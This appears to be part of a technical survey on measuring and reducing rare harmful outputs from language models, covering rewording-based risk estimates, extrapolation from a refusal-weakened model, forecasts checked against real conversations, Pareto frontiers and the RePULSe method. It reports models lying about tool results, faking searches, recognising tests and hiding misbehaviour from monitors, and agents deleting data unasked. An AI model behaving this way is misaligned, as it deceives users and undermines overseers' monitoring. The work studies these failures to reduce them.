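| Phi-4 | $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 45% |

The smallest estimates are unreliable, so the researchers also drew 100 ordinary samples for each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests with the original wording and to 61% with the rewording that had the highest estimated risk. That share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

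This compares one wording with the worst of 25, so it doesn't mean that rewording usually makes a request riskier. Some rewordings also weren't quite equivalent. One original request described a false credit card dispute as a way to "trick" a store, and the rewording left that out. Still, users phrase requests in many ways, and a low probability for one wording is weak evidence about the others.

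To predict the worst case among new queries, Angell and colleagues used a simpler method than the Gumbel line. If a share $F(\tau)$ of test queries have a bad-output probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if 2% of the test queries fail more than 10% of the time, the chance that 100 new queries include at least one such query is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%.

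A random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings formed a test set, which was used to predict the risk among the rest. The predictions were close to the actual results. But a random split puts rewordings of the same request on both sides, so the remaining queries were new wordings of requests already in the test set. Predicting the risk for new topics would be harder.

The formula also can't predict anything worse than the test contained. If no test query exceeds $\tau$, then $F(\tau) = 1$ and the predicted risk is zero. The Gumbel line avoids this by extrapolating. Angell and colleagues suggest using it with their estimates instead of with the probability of a fixed sentence.

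### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A 2026 method called logit path extrapolation keeps the query fixed and changes the model. It needs a second version of the model that fails more often, such as one whose refusals have been weakened by altering its activations. At each step of writing, it mixes the two models' token scores (the numbers that go into the softmax):

$$z_\alpha = \alpha\, z_{\text{original}} + (1 - \alpha)\, z_{\text{unsafe}}$$

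The mixture is the unsafe model at $\alpha = 0$ and the original at $\alpha = 1$. The method first finds a mixture that gives harmful answers at least half the time. It then moves towards the original in steps of 0.05, sampling up to 100 answers at each step, until it gets no harmful ones. Finally, it fits a line to the logarithm of the failure rates below 50% and extends it to $\alpha = 1$.

Suppose the mixture fails 10% of the time at $\alpha = 0.6$ and 1% of the time at $\alpha = 0.8$. The rate falls tenfold for each 0.2 increase in $\alpha$, so the estimate for the original model, at $\alpha = 1$, is 0.1%. If the rate at $\alpha = 0.8$ were 0.1% instead, a hundredfold drop, the estimate would be 0.001%.

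The evidence comes from Qwen3-4B and harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The task was to predict which requests that got no harmful answers in 100 samples would get at least one in 100,000 samples. The method did this as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples, and better than importance sampling. However, the importance sampling used the unsafe model unchanged, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

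The task also tested only whether the method ranks requests correctly. If every estimate were ten times too low, the ranking would be the same, so the result doesn't establish that the estimated rates are accurate.

The larger uncertainty is whether the logarithm of the failure rate keeps falling in a straight line where failures are too rare to observe. For a single token $x$, the mixture's probability is

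$$p_\alpha(x) = \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x)^{\alpha}\; p_{\text{unsafe}}(x)^{1-\alpha}}{Z_\alpha}$$

where $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The logarithm of the numerator is a straight line in $\alpha$, but $Z_\alpha$ changes too. A model can also fail in several ways, each with its own slope.

Suppose the unsafe model makes threats half the time and the original makes them once in a million answers, while both produce insults once in 100,000 answers. Almost all the failures sampled from the mixtures would be threats, so the line would give an estimate of about one in a million. The original model's true failure rate would be 11 times higher, and most of its failures would be insults. Importance sampling has the same weakness.

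### Checking forecasts against real conversations

Developers can compare a forecast with what happens after release, and OpenAI has published a comparison of this kind for ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replay real conversations with a new model:

1. Take a random sample of conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
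2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Have a judge, GPT-5 Thinking, check that answer for each of 20 behaviors.
4. After the release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The main test forecast the behavior of GPT-5.4 Thinking from conversations with GPT-5.2. The observed rates come from about 700,000 conversations in March 2026. The table shows eight of the behaviors, as rates per 100,000 answers:

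| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Forecast off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
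| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

"Lying about tools" means the model misstates or invents a tool's results. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

The researchers registered a first set of forecasts before the release. They then improved the simulation and, on April 20, 2026, registered the forecasts shown in the table. This was after the release but before they looked at the results.

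Most of the forecasts were close enough to be useful, but overall they were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average error, on the measure chosen in advance, was slightly higher. The forecasts made before the release had a similar result. The simulation did better on behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer for 8 of 11, but a developer doesn't know in advance which behaviors those will be.

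The simulation was better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. In 13 cases across three releases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts did so in 7.

In one of those cases, results on the difficult prompts were misleading. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 4.1% of the difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing, up from 1.8% for GPT-5, but in real conversations the rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. The difficult prompts overrepresent cases where earlier models failed, so a model can get worse on them while getting better on what people usually ask.

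Models can also often detect that they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behavior, it labeled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests. It gave that label to only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, that is therefore less likely to distort the rates measured in simulated conversations than those measured in traditional tests.

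### Where the forecasts went wrong

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the observed rates, but this one often didn't. Differences between the simulation and the real service caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change in what users asked between the two releases mattered less.

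That is encouraging, because developers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict their users. But the releases were only months apart, and a new feature that people use in new ways could change the queries much more.

Later reports from OpenAI give forecasts without a matching check against rates observed in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that 8.6 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol will break the harassment policy, and that disallowed sexual content will rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much. It reports that replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations gave rates within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones, at the median. That measures the quality of the simulation, but not the error from changes in what users ask.

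The 8.6 isn't comparable with GPT-5.4's observed rate of 63.4, because the simulation has changed and OpenAI warns that its policies and judges also change over time.

Agents, which carry out tasks with tools, are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff, in which a language model imitated the tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged actions that users would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged GPT-6 Astra on 34 tasks (0.063%) and GPT-5.6 Sol on 73 (0.135%).

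That difference is too large to be chance, but both rates come from simulations. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding the tasks where either model mentioned this made little difference, and Astra still got about 57% fewer of these flags. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to reveal misbehavior in its written reasoning, so the monitor may miss more of its failures.

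Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, zero flags in 54,218 tasks gives an upper limit of about one in 18,000 on the rate of such flags.

### Failures that traffic data misses

A forecast can match the observed rate even when both are wrong. Williams and colleagues use the same judge before and after a release, so if it misses half of the bad outputs each time, the two rates will still match. The comparison tests whether the simulation resembles real use, but only human checks of the judge can show how many bad outputs it misses.

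Simulation also can't reliably measure very rare failures, since even a million simulated conversations would probably not include a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The rarest of the 20 behaviors appeared about twice in 100,000 answers, so these comparisons don't test the long extrapolations that Jones and colleagues propose.

New kinds of failure can go unnoticed because nobody has written a judge for them. Williams and colleagues use an automated audit to look for them. It would have found calculator hacking before the behavior reached users in GPT-5.1, but that is only one fairly common behavior, and they found it in retrospect. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations. They take this to mean that no new kind of misbehavior occurs more than about three times in 100,000 answers, which assumes that the audit never misses a behavior with at least ten examples in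 the sample.

A single rate can also hide changes over time. For a typical behavior, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between successive models. Part of any difference between two releases could therefore reflect when the company took its samples, though some of the weekly variation may come from changes to the model's instructions.

The company also decides what to measure and publish. OpenAI's ChatGPT figures leave out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who opt out of having their data used to improve models. People who want to misuse a model may be more likely to use temporary chats or opt out, which would make the published rates too low for ChatGPT as a whole. Registering forecasts in advance makes it harder to drop embarrassing results, but outsiders still can't check the conversations.

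Outsiders can run a rougher version of the simulation. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with five OpenAI models. The resulting failure rates were within a factor of about three of the real ones on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. Outsiders can't see the models' private reasoning, but hiding it from the judge made the estimates only slightly less accurate on average.

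For six behaviors connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, the method's errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviors. This is probably because people rarely used chatbots as agents when WildChat was collected.

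## How a reward-versus-badness frontier is built and read

To choose between training methods, a developer has to compare returns and bad-output rates together. One trained model per method isn't enough, because most methods have settings that trade one measure against the other. Researchers therefore train many configurations, each of which is one method with one choice of settings:

1. Choose the settings to vary, such as the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty for a bad output.
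2. Train each configuration several times with different random seeds, which change the random choices made during training.
3. Have every trained model answer held-out prompts, meaning prompts that weren't in the training data, and measure its return and bad-output rate.
4. Average the results over the seeds and plot each configuration as one point.
5. Drop the dominated points and join the rest.

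One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier consists of the configurations that no other configuration dominates. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Configuration | Return | Bad-output rate | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.40% | none |
| B | 2.9 | 0.20% | none |
| C | 2.8 | 0.25% | B |
| D | 2.5 | 0.05% | none |
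| E | 2.4 | 0.30% | B, C and D |

The frontier is A, B and D. Moving along it from A to D, bad outputs get rarer and the return falls.

The frontier shows only what training achieved, which may be well short of the ideal tradeoff. For example, a larger penalty for bad outputs should in theory make them rarer, but *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that very large penalties make training unstable.

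### How firm is the order?

Suppose each rate in the table comes from 10,000 outputs, each for a different prompt. B then has 20 bad outputs and C has 25. If their true rates were equal, a gap of five or more would still appear in over half of such tests, so the data don't establish that B is safer than C. Detecting a true difference between 0.20% and 0.25% with 80% probability would take about 140,000 outputs from each.

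The returns are easier to tell apart. If the return varies between outputs with a standard deviation of 2, the gap of 0.1 between B and C is about 3.5 standard errors. So B probably has the higher return, but C might belong on the frontier as a slightly safer alternative. We can check this by redrawing all the counts at random, treating the measured rates as the true ones, and rebuilding the frontier each time. C is on the frontier in about one redraw in five.

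*Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (Branke, 2023) describes three errors that noise can cause. Noise can exclude a configuration that belongs on the frontier, as may have happened to C, or include one that doesn't belong. Even if the frontier has the right members, a developer may choose the wrong one because the measured values are inaccurate. For instance, D's five bad outputs are compatible with a true rate from 0.016% to 0.117%.

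Sampling more outputs from each training run can't remove the differences between runs. If the results of separate runs have a standard deviation of $s$, the usual 95% interval for their average is about $\pm 2.5s$ with three runs, $\pm 1.2s$ with five and $\pm 0.7s$ with ten. A plot of medians can also hide a rare bad run, which is the one a developer most needs to know about. If four runs fail 0.01% of the time and a fifth fails 0.5% of the time, the median is 0.01% but the average is 0.108%.

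### Reading the plot

With return on the horizontal axis and the bad-output rate on the vertical axis, the lower right corner is best. Some researchers plot the share of harmless answers instead, which makes the upper right corner best.

The rate needs a logarithmic axis if it covers a wide range. On a linear axis that runs up to 0.4%, rates of 0.05% and 0.005% are both close to the bottom, although one is ten times the other. A logarithmic axis gives every tenfold reduction the same distance. It cannot show zero, so a configuration with no bad outputs should appear as an upper limit on the rate, about 0.03% after 10,000 outputs.

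If two methods' frontiers cross, neither method is better overall. Suppose A, B and D all come from Method X, while Method Y has a frontier of two configurations: F, with a return of 3.2 and a rate of 0.30%, and G, with a return of 2.3 and a rate of 0.10%. The better method then depends on what the developer requires:

| Requirement | Best of Method X | Best of Method Y | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
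| Rate of at most 0.10% | D, return 2.5 | G, return 2.3 | X |
| Rate of at most 0.30% | B, return 2.9 | F, return 3.2 | Y |
| Return of at least 2.8 | B, rate 0.20% | F, rate 0.30% | X |
| Return of at least 3.0 | A, rate 0.40% | F, rate 0.30% | Y |

The same thing happens with classifiers that trade missed cases against false alarms. Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* gives an example of three classifiers, each best under a different limit on false alarms. Researchers who compare two methods at a single fixed rate may therefore have picked the rate that suits their own method.

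A developer who can decide how many points of return preventing a failure is worth doesn't need a fixed limit on failures. Over 10,000 outputs, moving from A to B gives up 1,000 points of return and prevents 20 failures, or 50 points per failure prevented. Moving from B to D gives up about 267 points per failure prevented. So A is best if preventing a failure is worth less than 50 points, D is best if it is worth more than 267, and B is best in between. This value is in addition to the low reward for bad outputs, which the return already includes.

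### When the line between two points is real

A developer can reach any combination on the line between two points of a frontier by choosing at random between the two models for each query, though no single trained model may achieve that combination. Provost and Fawcett prove the equivalent result for classifiers, using a weighted coin to make the choice.

Suppose the limit on bad outputs is 0.10%. Of the configurations in the first table, only D meets it, with a return of 2.5. If B answers a third of the queries and D answers the rest, the bad-output rate is exactly 0.10%, and the return is at least 2.63.

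Average reward and the bad-output rate mix exactly, because both are averages over outputs. The return can come out higher than the weighted average because of the KL penalty. If the developer uses model $p_1$ with probability $w$ and model $p_2$ otherwise, the combined distribution is $m = w\,p_1 + (1-w)\,p_2$, and

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{return}(m) = {} & w\,\text{return}(p_1) + (1-w)\,\text{return}(p_2) \\
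& + \frac{1}{\beta}\left[w\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_1 \,\|\, m) + (1-w)\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_2 \,\|\, m)\right]
\end{aligned}$$

The gain in the second line is never negative. It is largest when the two models give very different answers, but it can't exceed $\ln 2/\beta$, which is 0.14 when the penalty coefficient $1/\beta$ is 0.2. To measure the gain, researchers have to calculate the KL divergence using the mixture's probabilities. If they score each answer using only the model that wrote it, they get the plain weighted average.

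Mixing more than two models is unnecessary. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) proves this for control systems that trade cost against the probability of staying safe. The two models should be neighbors on the outer edge of the plot, as *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes. For example, mixing A and D to match B's rate of 0.20% gives a return of only 2.71, before any gain from the KL term, compared with B's 2.9.

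A configuration on the Pareto frontier can still have a lower return than a mixture of two others with the same rate of bad outputs. If B's return were 2.6, for example, neither A nor D would dominate it, but the mixture of A and D that matches B's rate would have a higher return.

On a plot with a logarithmic rate axis, a straight line between two points makes their mixtures look better than they are. An equal mixture of B and D has a rate of 0.125%, but the midpoint of the line between them is at 0.10%. The true mixtures form a curve above the line.

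The straight line can also be wrong if the vertical axis shows CVaR, the average reward of the worst outputs. Suppose one model always scores 5, while another scores −10 on 1% of its outputs and 5 on the rest. At the 0.1% level, their CVaRs are 5 and −10, so the line's midpoint is −2.5. But in an equal mixture of the two, 0.5% of outputs score −10, which includes all of the worst 0.1%, so the CVaR is −10.

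Mixing also has practical drawbacks. The developer has to run two models, and a user who keeps retrying a request will soon reach the riskier one.

### What makes a comparison unfair

A method looks better when its developers try more configurations, partly because a longer search can find better ones and partly through luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses a standard result about the highest of several noisy measurements. If all the configurations are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest measured return is on average about 1.03 standard errors too high with 4 configurations and 1.77 with 16. Each method should therefore get the same number of configurations and seeds, and equally sensible ranges for its settings.

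Equal computing budgets are harder to define. Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples because their own method needs about twice as many per update as the others. Their method therefore got about half as many updates. Giving every method the same number of updates would have let theirs use about twice the computation. When training is far from finished, this choice can determine which method performs better, so it is best to report both comparisons.

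Some methods need little training but a lot of computation for every answer. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) plots the gain in reward against KL divergence and calculates the highest gain possible at each divergence. Best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers to each query and returns the one with the highest reward, did best and came close to the limit, while three common fine-tuning methods (PPO, GRPO and DPO) fell well short. But neither axis shows the computation needed to generate the extra answers.

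Using different KL coefficients can also create a false difference between methods, since returns are comparable only under the same coefficient. Researchers can vary the coefficient during training, but they should calculate every return on the plot with a single coefficient. The base model, reward model, judge, test prompts and sampling settings should also be the same for all methods.

### Picking winners from noisy points

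Suppose ten configurations all have a true bad-output rate of 0.20%, and the developer tests each on 10,000 outputs. Each configuration should produce about 20 bad outputs, but the lowest count among the ten will be only about 13 on average. If the developer picks the configuration with the lowest count and calculates its rate from the same data, the reported rate will be about 0.13%, a third below the true rate.

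A fixed limit has the same problem. If the limit is 0.20%, a configuration with a true rate of 0.25% has about an 18% chance of appearing to meet it when measured on 10,000 outputs. If the developer tests five such configurations, there is a 64% chance that at least one appears to meet the limit.

Hu and Tang measured this effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version when it scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on held-out ones. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Only the instructions changed, not the models' weights, but choosing the best of several fine-tuned models creates the same kind of bias.

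The remedy is to choose configurations using one set of prompts and report their results on another. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the bias on average. Single estimates of the improvement were still off by about 6 percentage points, so the second set also needs to be large. For rare failures, it needs to produce enough outputs to include many bad ones.

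Statistical corrections are an alternative when fresh data is hard to get. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several for randomized experiments and finds that the best one depends on the goal. A correction that accurately estimates the selected option's value may not be the best for deciding which option to select.

### Hypervolume

Researchers often reduce a frontier to one number, its hypervolume. With two measures, this is the area between the frontier and a reference point that is worse than every configuration on both measures. The area contains every combination of reward and badness, up to the limits set by the reference point, that at least one configuration matches or beats.

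For Method X, take a reference point with a return of 2.0 and a rate of 0.50%. Since lower rates are better, each strip's height is 0.50 minus the lowest rate available at that return:

| Range of returns | Best configuration | Width × height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 2.5 | D | 0.5 × 0.45 | 0.225 |
| 2.5 to 2.9 | B | 0.4 × 0.30 | 0.120 |
| 2.9 to 3.0 | A | 0.1 × 0.10 | 0.010 |

Method X's total is 0.355 and Method Y's is 0.300, so X appears better. But if the reference rate is 1% instead of 0.50%, the totals become 0.855 for X and 0.900 for Y, and Y appears better.

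No choice of reference point is neutral. According to *R2 v2* (2024), a point far from the frontier gives extra weight to the frontier's ends, while a close one leaves out the configurations beyond it. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), which compares ways of training for helpfulness and harmlessness, places the point slightly beyond the worst result of any method on each axis. This treats all the methods alike, but adding one very poor method would move the point and could change the ranking of the others.

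*The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) explains that if one frontier dominates another, it always has the larger hypervolume. The reverse isn't true, since a frontier with the larger hypervolume can still be worse in places. The paper also notes that rescaling an axis, for example from percentages to fractions, doesn't change how frontiers rank by hypervolume.

Switching to a logarithmic axis can change how much an improvement raises the hypervolume. If D's rate of bad outputs fell from 0.05% to 0.005%, Method X's hypervolume would rise by only 6% on an ordinary axis but by 75% on a logarithmic one. A developer who cares about rare failures would barely see the improvement that matters most to them on the ordinary axis.

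Noise can improve a frontier's score too. Branke tested a related measure called R2, which averages the best available result over many weightings of the two objectives (lower is better). As measurement error grew from 0.01 to 0.2, the score improved from 12.7 to 7.1, although the solutions hadn't changed. Branke's corrected version uses the true quality of whichever solution someone would pick from the noisy results. It correctly got worse, from 13.0 to 13.4.

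Some of the chosen configurations may also turn out to dominate others on fresh data. Suppose a developer chooses A, B and D, and B beats A on both measures on fresh prompts. Dropping A would make the method look too good, because the developer might have deployed A. *Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) therefore calculates two frontiers from the fresh results. The optimistic frontier keeps the best of the chosen configurations, here B and D, and the pessimistic one keeps the worst, here A and D. The paper counts one method as better only if its pessimistic hypervolume is higher than the other's optimistic hypervolume.

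They tried this while tuning a random forest, a standard classifier, on credit data. Going from 200 to 500 configurations raised the hypervolume on the data used for selection from 0.643 to 0.656. But the pessimistic value on fresh data fell from 0.606 to 0.572, because the longer search had found more configurations that looked good only on the selection data.

### Attainment surfaces

Attainment surfaces show how much a frontier varies between training runs, which a single hypervolume can't. Each seed's frontier is built from all the configurations trained with that seed. The 50% attainment surface is the edge of the region that at least half of these frontiers reach. *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (Watanabe, 2023) describes software for drawing these surfaces.

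For example, suppose the limit on bad outputs is 0.10%, and the best returns under that limit for five seeds are 2.2, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6 and 2.8. Three of the five reach 2.5, so the 50% surface passes through 2.5 at that limit. All five reach 2.2, so the 100% surface passes through 2.2. Repeating this for every limit gives the full curves, and the distance between them shows how much the result depends on the seed.

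Attainment surfaces also allow a strict comparison between two methods. If the lowest return among Method X's seeds is higher than the highest return among Method Y's seeds at every limit on badness, then every run of X beat every run of Y. But each seed's frontier keeps the best of its noisy points, so the surfaces are too optimistic unless the researchers choose the configurations on one set of prompts and draw the surfaces from results on another.

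## Training experiments: the RePULSe comparison

In October 2025, Zhao and colleagues compared their training method, RePULSe (Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Low-reward Sequences), with standard reinforcement learning using frontiers of return against bad-output rate. RePULSe trains two models at once. One model learns to produce bad outputs, and the main model, which the developer wants to use, learns to make those outputs less likely.

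### Which outputs to train against

RePULSe starts by defining a target distribution, which says how often each output should turn up in the second model's samples. It takes the main model's probabilities and raises them for outputs with a low reward:

$$\sigma(x \mid c) = \frac{p_\theta(x \mid c)\, e^{-\beta_\sigma r(c,x)}}{Z(c)}$$

This has the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, but with the sign of the reward reversed. $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities for prompt $c$ add up to one. The setting $\beta_\sigma$ controls how strongly the target favors low rewards. The paper writes it as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the KL penalty.

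Suppose the main model gives a good answer (reward 3) 98.9% of the time, a poor one (reward 0) 1% of the time and an insult (reward −6) 0.1% of the time. The target distribution is then:

| $\beta_\sigma$ | Good answer | Poor answer | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 4% | 8% |
| 1 | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| 5 | almost 0 | almost 0 | over 99.99% |

The best values of $\beta_\sigma$ were generally between 5 and 30. At these values, the target depends much more on how bad an output is than on how common it is. At $\beta_\sigma = 10$, scoring one point lower multiplies an output's weight by about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million output that scores −7 gets more weight than a one-in-a-thousand output that scores −6.

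The target changes as the main model learns. When two outputs have the same low reward, the target gives more weight to the one the main model is currently more likely to produce. A fixed target based on the original model did worse in a small test.

### One step of training

Each training step uses a batch of prompts and goes as follows:

1. The second model, $q$, writes several answers to each prompt.
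2. The reward model scores them, and each answer $x_i$ gets the weight
$$w_i \propto \frac{p_\theta(x_i \mid c)\, e^{-\beta_\sigma r(c, x_i)}}{q(x_i \mid c)}$$
The weights for each prompt add up to one. They correct for the difference between the second model and the target, as in self-normalized importance sampling.
3. The training software updates the second model to bring it closer to the target.
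4. The main model writes its own answers to the same prompts, and the reward model scores those too.
5. The training software updates the main model using both sets of answers.

The last update moves the main model's weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[(r(c,x) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x \mid c)\right] \;-\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \sigma}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x \mid c)\right]$$

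averaged over the prompts. The first term is ordinary REINFORCE. The second lowers the probability of samples from the target, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. With $\alpha = 0$, the method is just REINFORCE. Zhao and colleagues tried values from 0.003 to 1 and usually got the best results between 0.1 and 0.2. Larger values reduced the return too much, and smaller ones had little effect on bad outputs.

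The second term helps because its push doesn't fade as a failure gets rarer. Take the earlier case with one good output worth 5 and one bad output worth −10. If the second model samples perfectly from the target and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the bad output's probability $p$ falls at a rate of about $30p^2 + 0.2p$ when it is small. The $0.2p$ comes from the added loss, and it is the larger part once the failure is rarer than about one in 150. On the scale where the first reduction takes ordinary training an hour, the times are:

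| Reduction in failure rate | Ordinary training | With the added loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.1% | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 10 hours | 22 minutes |
| 0.01% to 0.001% | 100 hours | 23 minutes |

Training two models takes about twice as much computation per step, but the advantage is still very large after doubling the last column to account for this. The advantage is much smaller in real training because the second model is imperfect and the outputs share weights.

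The weights for a prompt always add up to one, so the added loss lowers the probability of some answers even when none of the sampled answers is bad. When the prompt asks about the health benefits of water, for example, the worst of five answers may only be clumsy. This probably accounts for some of the return that RePULSe loses.

### Why the second model has to be different

An alternative to using a second model is to sample answers from the main model itself and give the worst ones the most weight. This has the same problem as ordinary training, because five answers to a prompt have only a 0.05% chance of including a one-in-10,000 failure. Zhao and colleagues used this version as one of their baselines, so the comparison shows how much the second model adds.

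A second model that produces only one kind of failure would also be a poor guide, so RePULSe trains it with an objective that penalizes gaps in coverage. The objective is a version of the KL divergence from the target to the second model, $D_{\text{KL}}(\sigma \,\|\, q)$. Suppose the target is half insults and half threats, but the second model produces threats only once in 1,000 outputs. If that rate falls to one in a million, $D_{\text{KL}}(\sigma \,\|\, q)$ rises from 2.8 to 6.2, while the divergence in the other direction, $D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \sigma)$, stays at about 0.69.

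The simplest way to do this is to raise the second model's probability of the heavily weighted answers. That worked about as well as the final method in the two-token experiment but worse in the larger ones. If all the sampled answers to a prompt were identical, the update made that answer more likely, and the second model could get stuck on it. The final method, adapted from the twisted sequential Monte Carlo work, subtracts a term that cancels the update when the samples are all the same.

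### Why every bad sample gets pushed down

When the researchers applied REINFORCE to the bad samples, the least bad ones became more likely. The added loss avoids this problem because it depends on how the bad samples compare with each other only through their weights.

Suppose the second model produces four answers with rewards of −6, −7, −8 and −9. If the baseline is their average, −7.5, the answer that scores −6 gets an upward push of 1.5, although it is terrible. If the baseline is instead 3, a typical reward for the main model's own answers, the four pushes become −9, −10, −11 and −12, and all four answers get less likely. Each push is 10.5 lower than before. RePULSe's added loss provides this equal downward push on all the samples. In preliminary tests, the version with the high baseline did about as well, so Zhao and colleagues kept the simpler loss.

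They also considered unlikelihood training, an existing alternative, but its push on a token shrinks as the token becomes less probable. At a probability of 0.0001, the push is about 10,000 times weaker than the push from RePULSe's loss, so unlikelihood training suits common failures better than rare ones.

### Transforming the reward instead

A developer could also make bad outputs count for more by changing the reward. Zhao and colleagues used this as a baseline, with the new reward

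$$r'(c,x) = r(c,x) - \alpha\, e^{-\beta_\sigma r(c,x)}$$

With $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta_\sigma = 0.3$, a reward of 5 drops only to 4.3, but a reward of −7 drops to −31.5.

In theory, this is closely related to RePULSe. If the main model's own answers replaced the second model's, the added loss would on average have the same effect as subtracting

$$\frac{\alpha}{Z(c)}\, e^{-\beta_\sigma r(c,x)}$$

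from the reward. The baseline leaves out $Z(c)$, which varies from prompt to prompt.

The size of that deduction is easiest to see with a simpler target that keeps only outputs below a reward cut-off. $Z(c)$ is then the bad-output probability, and the deduction for each bad output is $\alpha / P_{\text{bad}}(c)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a failure rate of one in 10,000, the deduction is 1,000 points, and it grows as failures get rarer. If a model were trained this way on its own samples, almost all batches would contain no failures, and an occasional batch would produce a huge correction. Using the second model's samples spreads the same total correction over every batch.

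Zhao and colleagues also tried the cut-off target in RePULSe itself, and it generally did worse. When no sample falls below the cut-off, the second model learns nothing from that prompt. The exponential target avoids this because some samples almost always score lower than others.

### The two-token experiment

The swear-word experiment tested the basic idea. A toxicity classifier provided the reward for DistilGPT2's two-token outputs, and an output counted as bad if it contained any of 19 listed tokens, mostly swear words.

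REINFORCE and PPO, another widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, soon stopped lowering the probability of bad outputs by much. RePULSe kept lowering it throughout training and ended with a far lower probability than either, with nearly the same average reward.

That result is easy to explain, though. Without a KL penalty, the model ended up repeating harmless words, so avoiding swear words didn't make its output any less useful. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 10 produced a tradeoff between return and bad outputs, and RePULSe reached lower bad-output probabilities than REINFORCE with a transformed reward, at similar returns. The experiment with the penalty used only three training runs per configuration.

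The experiment also has an advantage over the larger ones because it used a word list instead of the reward model to identify bad outputs. The two still overlap a lot, since a toxicity classifier gives low scores to swear words, but they don't match exactly. Late in training, the second model's typical outputs contained a milder swear word that isn't on the list.

### Two larger experiments

The larger experiments used instruction-following models and a wide range of prompts:

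| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Parameters | 135 million | 1 billion |
| Reward model | DeBERTa-v3-large-v2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B |
| Longest output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| KL penalty coefficient | 0.2 | 2 |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Bad output | reward below −5 | reward below −7 |
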